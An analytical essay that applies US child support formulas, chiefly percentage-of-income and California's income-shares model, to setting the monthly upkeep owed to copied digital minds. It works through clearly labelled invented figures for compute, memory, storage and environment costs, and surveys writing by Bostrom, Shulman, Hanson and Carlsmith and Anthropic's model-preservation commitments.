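# Child support formulas as a model for setting the upkeep owed to digital copies

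## How child support formulas work, and the question they raise for copies

Child support is money that a noncustodial parent pays towards the cost of raising a child who lives mainly with someone else, usually the other parent. The custodial parent receives the money and spends it on the child's food, housing, clothing and other needs. Each US state has an official formula for the amount, called a guideline, and courts presume that the result is right unless someone shows otherwise. California's public child support programme alone had 988,396 cases in federal fiscal year 2025, according to a draft review of the state's guideline, Judicial Council of California's *Child Support* (2026).

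Child support guidelines turn a duty to maintain a child into a monthly sum. Anyone who had to provide for a copied digital mind would face the same task. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, and a copy is a digital mind that is made by duplicating another and then runs separately. People disagree about whether such minds could be conscious and whether their welfare would matter. If it does matter, and the parties behind a copy owe it something, someone would still have to work out how much they owe in total and how to divide it among them.

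### From judges' discretion to numeric guidelines

Until the mid-1980s, American judges mostly set child support case by case, weighing factors listed in state statutes. *The Parents’ Fair Share (PFS) Demonstration*, a report on a programme for noncustodial parents, gives typical factors: the resources and needs of each parent and of the child, the standard of living the child would have had if the marriage had lasted, and the child's physical and emotional condition. These lists had no rule for turning the factors into an amount, so two conscientious judges could hear the same facts and set very different awards. *Legislating Adequacy*, drawing on a 1987 study by Williams, reports that awards fell short of what economic studies found children to cost, that people in similar circumstances received dissimilar orders, and that courts without a common standard worked inefficiently.

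Congress replaced this arrangement in two steps. The Child Support Enforcement Amendments of 1984 required states to establish numeric guidelines, but the officials who set orders did not have to use them, as *Child Support Models and the Perception of “Fairness”* (Noyes, 2011) explains. The Family Support Act of 1988 made the guideline amount presumptively correct and required states to review their guidelines at least every four years.

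The advisory panel that recommended the stronger rule also drew up eight nonbinding principles for states, and Noyes gives several of them. Both parents should share in the child's support. States should consider the parents' own subsistence needs, though each parent should still provide at least a minimum. A child's basic needs come first, but if a parent lives well above that level, the child should benefit too. A parent with several children owes part of his or her income to each of them. These principles carry over to copies fairly easily, except perhaps the last, which becomes very demanding when one party can have a thousand dependants within an afternoon.

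Several California counties had their own guidelines before Congress acted. In 1986 the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adapted a formula from Santa Clara County's schedule and let each county use either that formula or its own. The 1988 Act cast doubt on these differing county rules. After a temporary guideline, the legislature adopted a single statewide formula in 1993. According to the Judicial Council, the legislature first changed the formula's percentages and income ranges in September 2024.

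### What federal law requires

The current federal conditions are in section 302.56 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 45 C.F.R. 302.56, which eCFR's *Guidelines for setting child support orders* reproduces. States must meet them to win federal approval of their child support plans. The regulation leaves the choice of formula to the state, and it contains no figure for what a child costs. Its main conditions are these:

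- The guideline must use specific descriptive and numeric criteria and must result in a computed obligation.
- It must consider all the noncustodial parent's earnings and income, along with other evidence of ability to pay. States may choose whether to consider the custodial parent's income.
- It must allow for the basic subsistence needs of a noncustodial parent who can pay little. One method is a self-support reserve, meaning income that a payer may keep to live on before paying support.
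- If a state lets courts impute income (treat a payer as having income because the payer could earn it or has not disclosed it), the guideline must consider that person's actual circumstances, such as assets, job history, health and the local labour market.
- It may not treat imprisonment as voluntary unemployment.
- It must address the child's health care.
- At each four-yearly review the state must consider economic data on the cost of raising children, and must analyse case data on how courts have applied the guideline and how often they have departed from it.

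Several of these conditions, including the subsistence and imprisonment rules, date only from December 2016. In its fact sheet *Flexibility, Efficiency, and Modernization in Child Support Enforcement Programs*, the federal child support office (OCSS) explained that orders beyond a parent's means can lead to unmanageable debt, less employment and work in the underground economy, and that it wanted payments children could rely on. The worry about unreliable payments applies at least as strongly to copies, because a child whose support arrives late usually still has a home, whereas a copy whose hardware bill goes unpaid may stop running.

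A court must presume that the guideline amount is the correct amount of support until someone gives it sufficient reason not to. This is called a rebuttable presumption. Under the statute, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *State Guidelines for Child Support Awards*, a court can rebut the presumption by finding, in writing or on the record, that the guideline would be unjust or inappropriate in the particular case. The state sets the criteria for such findings, and the regulation requires them to consider the child's best interests. If a guideline gives $900 a month and the judge thinks $700 is right, the judge may order $700 but must record the $900 and justify the difference. Such a decision is called a deviation. Judges therefore keep some discretion, and anyone who reads the order can see how they used it.

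Within these limits, the states have adopted three models, which Noyes compares. Under the percentage-of-income model, support is a set percentage of the paying parent's income alone. Under the income-shares model, support is the amount parents with the same combined income would spend on the child, and each parent owes a share in proportion to income. Under the Melson formula, each payer first keeps a reserve, then pays toward the child's basic needs, and then pays the child a percentage of what remains.

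Income shares is now by far the most common model. Forty states, including California, and the District of Columbia use it, according to a January 2026 count that the Judicial Council of California cites. All three models assume that the custodial parent spends money on the child directly, so only the noncustodial parent's share becomes a payment.

### Copier, developer and host

Three parties have a role somewhat like a parent's toward a digital copy. The copier is the person, company or digital mind that decides to make the copy. The developer is the organisation that built the original mind. The host is whoever operates the hardware on which the copy runs. For example, an accounting firm might duplicate the digital mind it uses for the tax season, on machines rented from a data centre. The firm is the copier, the data centre is the host, and the laboratory that built the original is the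 developer. When the season ends, the firm may have no more work for the copy, which still needs somewhere to run. One party can also fill all three roles, as when a laboratory copies its own system and runs the copy on its own machines.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) offer some support for charging upkeep to the original developer and to whoever creates the copy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they tentatively propose that both have a moral obligation to consider an AI's welfare if it meets the threshold for moral status. An obligation to consider someone's welfare does not by itself establish a duty to pay a monthly sum, however. The proposition also leaves out the host, unless the host made the copy. The argument for including the host is that it resembles a custodial parent, because the costs arise on its premises and it has day-to-day control over whether the copy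 runs.

### Cheap to make, costly to keep

The amount of upkeep becomes a pressing question because a digital copy costs much less to make than to keep running. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that software can be reproduced exactly, quickly and easily if hardware is available. But a copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. They expect sustaining a humanlike digital mind to become far cheaper than sustaining a human, so the bill for a single copy might be modest. They are concerned about the number of copies, because a population that can duplicate itself at will could grow exponentially until it met some other constraint. It could grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

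Some copies might earn enough to support themselves for a while. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that wages fall towards machine subsistence if people keep producing minds and hardware until a mind's wage only just covers its marginal cost. An older mind that does less with the same hardware may then earn too little to cover its own running costs. They describe a possible world of digital minds that are psychologically mature and could live long, yet have very short life expectancies without subsidy.

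Public money may not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if fast-copying minds had the same claim as humans to a universal basic income, they could quickly exhaust the state's capacity to pay, and an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. In their later paper, they conclude that a universal safety net would require regulations on reproduction in the short run. Unless the state is willing to impose such limits, the natural people to charge are those who decide on the copying or profit from it.

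A thought experiment in the earlier paper comes close to requiring a support formula. If humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict how fast anyone could reproduce, since otherwise some people would create great numbers of children they could not support. Shulman and Bostrom mention two possible restrictions, a quota of permits and a bond. Under the bond, prospective parents would have to post enough money to meet their offspring's needs before creating them. A quota needs only a ceiling on numbers, but setting a bond requires knowing what one dependant's needs cost over some period, and the paper does not explain how to work that out.

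Bostrom and Shulman also want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, partly because the creators may be firms or states without anything like parental sympathy. Here too they leave open what an adequate life would cost. The closest they come to a rate is a suggestion that it may be reasonable to spend perhaps 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on storing enough information to reconstruct it later, which would make revival possible but would not pay for any runtime.

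Two copies that run separately at full speed take roughly twice the computing of one, so the second adds to the bill whether or not it counts as a second person. Shulman and Bostrom call it unclear whether a near-exact copy would be a new person or another instantiation of the same one, and a sceptic might argue that an exact copy is not a further person with further needs. The answer could still affect what the parties owe, for instance if merging two copies that had barely diverged harmed nobody.

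The old complaints against case-by-case child support seem worse for copies than for children. Siblings with different support orders at least differ in age and needs, but a gap between the allowances of two identical copies started within the same minute would be hard to defend. Courts also could not hold a hearing for each of ten thousand copies. But a formula with a cost estimate that was too low would short-change all ten thousand. American guidelines draw on decades of research into what families spend on children, and there is no such record for copies. This is a reason to keep both the option to deviate from the formula and the periodic review if one borrows the rest of the child support model.

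Limited searches found no published formula for a copy's upkeep, meaning the compute, memory, runtime and environment it needs each month, or their price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the protection of digital welfare, and rights such as holding property or receiving wages, as matters societies may soon need to decide. It does not survey statutes, so some jurisdiction may already recognise upkeep as a debt. Applying child support formulas to copies therefore means combining existing rules for children with assumptions about what a copy needs, the price of those needs and who pays.

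### An invented example

The following figures are invented and describe one copy in one month. The unit of computing is the accelerator-hour, one hour's use of one AI chip.

| Item | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Copier's income, after taxes and running costs | $6,000 a month |
| Developer's income, on the same basis | $3,000 a month |
| Host's income, on the same basis | $1,000 a month |
| Price of an accelerator-hour | $2 |
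| Copy's own earnings | none |
| Copy's basic need | 700 accelerator-hours, or $1,400 a month |

The basic need is 700 chip-hours a month, which one chip could supply by running almost nonstop for 30 days (720 hours), or seven chips by running for 100 hours each. The incomes are small for companies that build or host digital minds, and a real developer might well be richer than the copier. Small, round numbers keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and the order of the three incomes affects only the shares.

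The host could not support the copy alone on these figures, because its whole income is $400 less than the copy needs. The copier could, with $4,600 left over. But the copier's entire income would cover only four copies, at $5,600, and the three parties' combined $10,000 would cover only seven, at $9,800. An eighth copy might cost almost nothing to make, but it would raise the monthly need to $11,200.

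## What a copy must be given: compute, memory, runtime and environment

Courts rarely have to spell out what a child needs before they set support, but whoever sets support for a copy has to, because the cost depends on how large the mind is, how fast it runs and for how long. The figure of 700 accelerator-hours a month for the hypothetical copy assumes that it occupies two chips at ordinary speed and should get 350 hours of experience a month. Either assumption could easily be wrong, and the number of chips could be far off.

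### The monthly cost

A copy's needs come in different units:

- Compute is the calculation that produces the copy's thoughts. Engineers give its rate in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic sums on numbers in a form of scientific notation) per second. The bill counts it in accelerator-hours.
- Working memory keeps the copy's current state where the chips can reach it quickly. Its unit here is the terabyte-hour, meaning a trillion bytes for one hour.
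- Storage keeps the copy, or a backup of it, on disk. Its unit is the terabyte-month.
- Runtime is the number of clock hours for which the copy is running. It has no price of its own, but compute and working memory both grow with it.
- Environment is everything the copy can perceive and act on, such as a simulated room, a text channel or other minds. It enters the bill as a monthly sum in dollars.

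The cost for the month is then:

```
cost = (A × s × h × p) + (M × h × m) + (S × q) + E
```

A is the number of accelerators the copy needs to run at ordinary speed, which is the original's speed for a copied AI and a living human brain's speed for an emulated one. The copy's actual speed, s, is a multiple of ordinary speed, so 0.5 means half speed. h is the runtime in clock hours, and p is the price of an accelerator-hour. M is working memory in terabytes, and m is the price of a terabyte-hour. S is storage in terabytes, q is the monthly price per terabyte, and E is the cost of the environment.

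Multiplying a copy's speed by its runtime gives the hours it experiences, if subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, as Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose. On their view, running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience. A theory on which very slow running diminishes experience would undermine this proposal.

If x stands for experienced hours, the compute cost is A × x × p. This doesn't depend on speed, because an hour of the copy's experience takes the same amount of compute at any speed. The copy occupies working memory for as long as it runs in real time, so the memory cost is M × (x ÷ s) × m, which doubles when the speed halves.

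### 350 hours at full speed and at half speed

Suppose the copy needs one terabyte of working memory at 10 cents per terabyte-hour, two terabytes of storage at $10 per terabyte per month, and $45 a month for its environment. These figures are invented, as are the two accelerators and the $2 price.

| | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced hours | 350 | 350 |
| Clock hours | 350 | 700 |
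| Accelerators in use at once | 2 | 1 |
| Accelerator-hours | 700 | 700 |
| Compute | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Working memory | $35 | $70 |
| Storage | $20 | $20 |
| Environment | $45 | $45 |
| Total | $1,500 | $1,535 |

So running the copy at half speed saves nothing and adds $35. The $1,400 basic need in the invented example covers only compute, leaving out about $100 in other costs to keep the numbers round.

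Slowing a copy down saves the payer money only if the copy gets less experience that month. Half speed is about the slowest the copy can run and still fit its 350 hours of experience into the 720 hours of a 30-day month. At quarter speed, running without a break, it would get 180 hours, and the compute would cost $720.

The half-speed column also applies only if the copy fits on one chip. If its state fills the memory of both chips, the host has to reserve both for the full 700 hours, even though each is idle half the time. Unless other work can use the idle time, the copy needs 1,400 accelerator-hours, or $2,800, for the same 350 hours of experience.

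### How far cost follows speed

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) considers "ems", his term for models of particular human brains running on computers. He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he explains that the brain does many things in parallel, using cells whose signals change far more slowly than electronic circuits, so hardware could speed up a lot before reaching a physical limit.

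The cost of running an em stops being proportional to its speed at both very high and very low speeds. In the book's chapter *Scales*, Hanson uses "top cheap" speed to mean the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional. Above that speed, a 1 per cent speedup adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the em approaches the fastest feasible speed, perhaps a billion times human speed.

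Memory limits how much can be saved by running an em slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning with two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice the computing power, but both need about the same memory to hold the contents of their brains. Halving an em's speed nearly halves its daily cost while compute makes up most of that cost, but slowing it further saves very little once memory makes up most of it.

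The crossover is the speed at which the two costs are equal, or s = (M × m) ÷ (A × p) in the notation above. With the invented prices, that is $0.10 divided by $4, or one-fortieth of ordinary speed. Grace reports that Hanson's middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. The figures differ so much because the crossover depends on the price of memory relative to compute. The invented price is for fast memory beside the chips, but a mind that had one thought a year could presumably use much cheaper memory.

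None of these extremes matters much for a copy that runs at between half and full speed. A more practical worry is that Hanson has in mind hardware made for emulation, while a payer today would be renting general AI chips. When a host spreads one mind over more chips, the chips spend more time exchanging data, and steps that must run in sequence don't get faster. The last doubling of speed could therefore cost well over double. A guideline could reasonably treat cost as proportional to speed near the original's own speed and require the cost to be measured for anything much faster.

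### Where the 700 accelerator-hours come from

The 350 hours are a judgement about a decent minimum. Over 30 days, they come to 11 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is less than a person's waking day. Giving a copy a full 16-hour day would take 480 hours and cost $1,920, and running it continuously would cost $2,880. A copied human brain might also need sleep, and a sleeping emulation still uses compute.

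The figure of two accelerators is based on an estimate that one mind needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations a second. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computation required. The first adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The second starts with a part of the brain whose job artificial systems already do fairly well, such as the retina, and scales up the computation those systems use. The third uses the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on computation to set an upper bound. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, uses the brain's communication bandwidth.

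Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that neuroscientists do not agree on the matter.

For hardware, Carlsmith used the V100, a chip that delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. Ten of them would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The invented example assumes newer chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the copy's actual workload, so the copy needs two. A manufacturer's published peak would be a poor basis for a support order, since real work rarely reaches it. A real order would also need a current quote for hiring the chips.

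At that chip speed and $2 an hour, Carlsmith's range gives the following bills for 350 hours:

| Compute for one mind | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.02 | 7 | $14 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2 | 700 | $1,400 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 200 | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2 million | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

The host in the example could support 71 copies on its $1,000 a month at the bottom of the plausible range, but at the top, all three parties together could not run one copy for a full day.

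Memory could also upset the estimate. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, but he says that in practice these are often the bottleneck. He cites Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. At the invented price, 10,000 terabytes of working memory would cost $1,000 an hour. Memory for the copy's month would then cost $350,000 at full speed and $700,000 at half speed, so a payer would save money by running such a mind faster.

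Carlsmith's figures are also about performing tasks, which may not be the same as having experiences. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the brain's inputs and outputs might not be detailed enough to be conscious, though he guesses that it would be.

Most copies duplicate a mind that is already running, so the host can meter the original for a week to see how many chips and how much memory it uses. The brain estimates matter mainly to someone planning an emulation that does not exist yet, or setting a bond in advance. Carlsmith notes that training an AI system to do something takes far more computing than running it afterwards, but a copy starts with the results of training, so its bill does not include it.

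### What counts as one copy

The meter measures how much computing is done, but someone still has to decide how many minds are doing it. The answer is fairly obvious for an emulated person on a dedicated machine, but less so for a chatbot. Its developer trains one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Hosts load the weights onto many machines, and each running instance may carry on many conversations at once. The set of weights could count as one mind, or each running instance could, or each conversation.

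In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) describes one model on one cluster of chips holding conversations as a hundred virtual friends. He counts a hundred individuals because he wants to measure how many individuals users would think they are dealing with.

Suppose the hundred conversations together use 700 accelerator-hours a month, which costs $1,400 whether the chips are running one mind or a hundred. If every mind has a claim to 350 hours on two chips of its own, the amount owed depends on how many minds there are. One mind would already have received its $1,400 of upkeep, while a hundred would be due $140,000, before any savings from sharing hardware. Most of the extra runtime would come after the users had logged off. The payer therefore has a motive to count each set of weights as one mind, however many conversations it is running.

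A copy has to run separately, so weights stored on a disk do not count. The definition does not settle whether each conversation is separate enough. Shiller scores candidates on five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A ten-minute chat that leaves no memory scores poorly on learning and not very well on consistent goals over time, whereas an agent that has worked for a month on its own files may score well on all five. A guideline might therefore grant monthly hours to instances that keep a continuing memory, and a smaller allowance to short conversations.

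Some threshold of this kind seems hard to avoid. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts and told them to consider only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's, so that disagreements about large populations of minds with slight welfare wouldn't confuse the answers. Such an exclusion is harder to justify in a support formula, because the excluded minds would still exist and might still be owed something.

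Short-lived copies raise the question of when the duty ends. Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start with the working day and stop or retire by its close. He thinks ems would see the end of such a copy as forgetting part of a day rather than as death. If a spur does see it that way, it may need runtime only for its working hours. Bostrom and Shulman would be wary of relying on this. They argue that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly where someone has engineered the consent. A firm that copies one compliant worker a million times comes close to engineering it.

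### Whether pausing or slowing a copy takes anything from it

A host could give the copy all 350 hours by running it without a break for just under 15 days, then pause it for the rest of the month. A paused mind has no experiences, so it cannot be bored or in pain, and when it resumes it carries on from the same thought. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and a two-week pause looks like a milder case. If what matters is the total amount of good experience, the timing of the pause makes no difference.

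However, a paused copy that had friends, a job or a lawsuit would come back to find that other people had moved on or made decisions without it. Running a copy very slowly has the same effect. Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds looks a lot like dying. She calculates that, at Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems, a mind that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

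Running a copy slowly also exposes it to a risk it would not feel. Hanson notes that retirement at low speed costs very little, but that the instability of the surrounding civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. The host's finances pose the same risk on a smaller scale. A copy run at half speed needs twice as much calendar time to live through the same amount of experience, which leaves twice as long for its host to go bankrupt.

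Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) announced an article by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that considered the ethics of stopping emulations. According to Gizmodo, he thinks researchers must consider the harm that death and the end of experience might do to conscious software. BioEdge quotes his argument that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it would be wrong to do the same to the equivalent emulation. Sandberg saw that this could lead to a large number of emulation "patients" that need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. BioEdge also raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

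The disagreement is about whether a mind has an interest only in how much it experiences or also in when. If only the amount matters, a pause harms the copy when it reduces the total, and a pause with no end date may mean the copy never experiences anything again. If friendships and projects matter as well, even a short pause can do damage, depending on what it interrupts. Without settling this, a guideline could state the basic need in experienced hours, so that nobody can meet it by leaving a copy switched off, and set a separate limit on how long a pause may last without the copy's agreement. The copy could still choose to run slowly. A payer who could afford only $720 might offer quarter speed, which seems better than stopping the copy altogether, provided somebody makes up the missing hours later.

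A pause is also only as safe as the stored state. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to keep the full state of every instance at the point where it ends. If that costs too much, they would keep enough to reconstruct it exactly, such as the trained model, its training data, the random seeds and the user's keystrokes. Their suggested 0.1 per cent of the running budget comes to $1.40 a month for the invented copy, well short of the $20 in the table, and buys 140 gigabytes at the assumed price. But copies of the same model could share one stored set of weights, and each would need to store only its own differences. Hanson thinks ems could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. That rate would produce 4,200 archives in a 350-hour month, so the storage bill depends heavily on how many are kept.

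### What a decent environment would include

The $45 for environment is the least certain item in the table, partly because minds differ widely in what they need. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg thinks an emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated world. An AI that has never had a body may need neither, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human.

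Virtual scenery is probably cheap, since Hanson expects ems to spend their leisure in virtual realities of spectacular comfort and beauty even though their wages barely cover their hardware. Companionship costs far more. He says it is usually prohibitively expensive to fill a virtual world with active, intelligent background characters, presumably because a convincing character takes about as much computing as a person. In the invented example, 50 hours with a companion who runs only for that purpose would cost $200, more than four times the whole environment budget. Two copies that are already running need no extra compute to spend those hours together. A rule allowing copies to contact one another could therefore do more for them than a larger allowance.

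Contact also depends on speed. Hanson points out on his blog that ems who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds, and that those who talk to humans would run at close to human speed. A slow em could move to faster hardware for a conversation. If the half-speed copy had human friends, it would therefore need some hours at full speed. These would use no more compute per experienced hour than the rest of its month.

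Variety also matters, at least for minds that can get bored, and more money would help provide it. Gizmodo mentions that virtual environments might prove too dull for emulations and need improving.

Money does much less to prevent abuse. A host could spend the full $45 on a good simulated house and torment the copy inside it. Bostrom and Shulman note that digital minds could be imprisoned or severely mistreated inside a computer without anyone outside seeing, and they suggest something like child protective services. An inspector could itself be a digital mind that examines the private machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memory of everything else. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that, so far as anyone can find a zero point between a life going well and going badly, minds should spend the overwhelming part of their subjective time above it and never fall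 far below it.

Karnofsky imagines specific rules in a story about the first digital people, which he admits is somewhat optimistic. Each person learns that they are digital and how to contact key people. Their first environment is free of violence and has plenty of virtual food and water, and they start with some money in a bank account. The server's owner may not significantly change the environment without their consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.

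His most demanding rule is that every digital person starts with a prepaid contract that keeps them running, if they wish, until at least 100 years after the birth of the human they came from. For the copy of a 30-year-old at $1,400 a month, that is 70 years of upkeep, or $1,176,000 before any discount for paying early. The copier in the invented example, with $6,000 a month, would need more than 16 years of income to buy the contract. Monthly support makes copying possible for people who could never pay that much, but the copy then faces the risk of a missed payment every month.

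The rights to stop and to refuse changes let the copy object, but an objection is worth little if only the host hears it. The cheapest useful standard might be a message channel to someone outside, which the host may not close. It would cost almost nothing to run, but it needs a person or office with a duty to answer, and the copier's monthly payment will not create one. Environment standards therefore have to be conditions separate from the formula, which apply however much the payers spend.

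### What Anthropic does for its models

AI laboratories have begun to provide a few of these things, though for models in general and without conceding that they owe them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in public. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might lead to digital minds.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which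 Anthropic then developed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

In terms of the cost equation, Anthropic has committed to paying for storage. Weights hold what a model learned in training but not what happened in a particular conversation, so keeping them does not preserve any single instance in the way Bostrom and Shulman have in mind. Anthropic calls the commitment small and low-cost. It says it retires models because of runtime costs, since the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number it serves.

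The company has made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept the model available to paying users of its chat service and to others on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside of answering people's questions. Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them.

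Anthropic gives Opus 3 a small amount of runtime to write essays because the model asked for something like it. The rest of Opus 3's runtime depends on how many people want to talk to it. Anthropic has made no similar promise for its other models, but its *Model deprecations* lists dates before which it does not expect to retire them, in several cases September 2027, so their users at least have some warning.

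## Setting the amount by percentage of income or by income shares

The two most common child support models start from the payers' incomes rather than a list of the child's needs, so neither is guaranteed to cover the hypothetical copy's basic needs, which cost $1,400 a month. On the same invented incomes, a percentage of the copier's income comes to $1,020, while income shares gives $2,500.

### A percentage of one payer's income

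The percentage that a noncustodial parent owes depends on the number of children. Wisconsin's rate for one child is 17 per cent. In the standard it drew up in the 1980s, the rate reached 34 per cent for five or more children, according to Department of Justice Canada's *State of Wisconsin*. Texas starts at 20 per cent for one child and adds five points for each further child, up to 40 per cent for five. A parent of six or more owes at least as much as a parent of five. These Texas rates come from a law firm's guide, Ashmore Law's *How does child support work in Texas?*

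Wisconsin applies its percentages to gross income, before taxes, while Texas applies its percentages to net resources, which are roughly what remains after taxes and some other deductions. Texas publishes charts to help courts convert gross income to net resources, most recently the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *2025 Revised Tax Charts* (2025).

The hypothetical copier's $6,000 is already net of taxes and running costs, so it fits the Texas method, which takes 20 per cent of net income and gives $1,200. Wisconsin's rate of 17 per cent would give $1,020 on the same $6,000, but a Wisconsin court would start from gross income, which is larger. If the copier grossed $8,000, it would owe $1,360 in Wisconsin.

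At $2 an accelerator-hour, $1,020 buys 510 accelerator-hours, enough for 255 of the 350 hours of experience that make up the basic need. The copier would have to earn about $8,235 a month for 17 per cent to cover the whole need. A copier earning $60,000 a month would owe $10,200, more than seven times the need, unless the state capped the income it counted, as Texas does at $11,700 a month.

Percentages designed for families can also leave each copy with too little when the copier makes many. Under the Texas rate, five copies would receive $2,400 of the copier's $6,000, or $480 each. For a thousand copies, the guideline requires only that the total be at least $2,400, so each could receive $2.40, enough to pay for 36 minutes of experience a month.

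### Whether a host spends on the copy as a custodial parent does

Critics of the percentage model mainly complain that it ignores the custodial parent's income and so seems to put the heavier burden on the other parent. Its defenders reply that the custodial parent spends money directly on the child. Under the preface to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child Support Standard*, custodial parents are expected to do this, and the child's basic needs are presumed to be met unless someone shows otherwise with clear and convincing evidence.

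The defence also rests on the research behind the flat percentages, which Noyes explains found that parents in intact families spent a very similar share of income on their children whatever they earned. If that is right, a court can set one parent's contribution without asking what the other earns, since a custodial parent with $3,000 a month would presumably already be spending 17 per cent of it, or $510, on the child.

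The presumption is plausible for a parent who shares a home with the child, because the child benefits from the rent, heating and groceries. It is less plausible for a commercial host, which supplies chips and electricity but normally bills someone for them. If the host charges the copier $2 an accelerator-hour, and that price covers its costs and probably a profit, it is selling a service to the copier rather than contributing to the copy's upkeep. Crediting the host with 17 per cent of its $1,000 income would therefore count $170 of support that it had not given.

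A guideline could instead credit the host only for runtime it supplies free, or for the discount when it charges less than the market price. This would be easier to check than a parent's spending. Officials in Alaska told Noyes that complaints about fairness at public hearings were usually about how custodial parents spent the money they received. A host's meter records how many accelerator-hours the copy used, but someone other than the host would need access to it.

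Even if the host actually contributed $170, the copy would have $1,190, still $210 short of its basic need. The developer would pay nothing, because the percentage model is designed for a single payer. A court could extend the model by charging the developer 17 per cent as well, which would add $510 and bring the total to $1,700. But a standard written for one noncustodial parent contains no basis for either including or excluding the developer.

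### A share of the combined income

A court using income shares divides a total, called the basic obligation, between the parents. Some states set that total with a published table of dollar amounts for each level of combined income, whereas California uses percentages that change with income.

The Judicial Council of California gives the current percentages for one child, before the state adjusts for the time the child spends with each parent. In the table below, "income" means both parents' combined monthly income after taxes and certain other deductions. The last column contains a worked example for each band.

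| Combined income a month | Fraction for one child | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $0–$2,900 | 0.165 + income ÷ 82,857 | $2,500 gives 19.5%, or $488 |
| $2,901–$5,000 | 0.131 + income ÷ 42,149 | $4,000 gives 22.6%, or $904 |
| $5,001–$10,000 | 0.25 | $10,000 gives 25%, or $2,500 |
| $10,001–$15,000 | 0.10 + 1,499 ÷ income | $12,000 gives 22.5%, or $2,699 |
| Over $15,000 | 0.12 + 1,200 ÷ income | $20,000 gives 18%, or $3,600 |

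In the invented example, the copier, developer and host have a combined income of $10,000, so the basic obligation is $2,500. The copier has 60 per cent of the income and owes $1,500, the developer owes $750, and the host owes $250. If the host counts as the custodial parent, it can supply its share as 125 free accelerator-hours, and the other two pay $2,250 in money. If the full $2,500 went to compute, the copy would get 625 hours of experience a month, or nearly 21 hours a day.

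The copier's $1,500 is exactly 25 per cent of its own $6,000. Writing r for the rate and C, D and H for the incomes of the copier, developer and host shows why:

```
copier's share = r × (C + D + H) × C ÷ (C + D + H) = r × C
```

If the income-shares rate is the same at every level of combined income, the other parties' incomes cancel out, and the copier owes the same amount as under a percentage model with that rate. The two models give different amounts only because the income-shares rate changes with combined income.

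### Why the percentage falls at high incomes

For combined incomes between $10,001 and $15,000, California's formula amounts to $1,499 plus 10 per cent of that income. Above $15,000, each additional dollar of income adds 12 cents to the obligation. In these ranges, the obligation rises with income but falls as a percentage of it.

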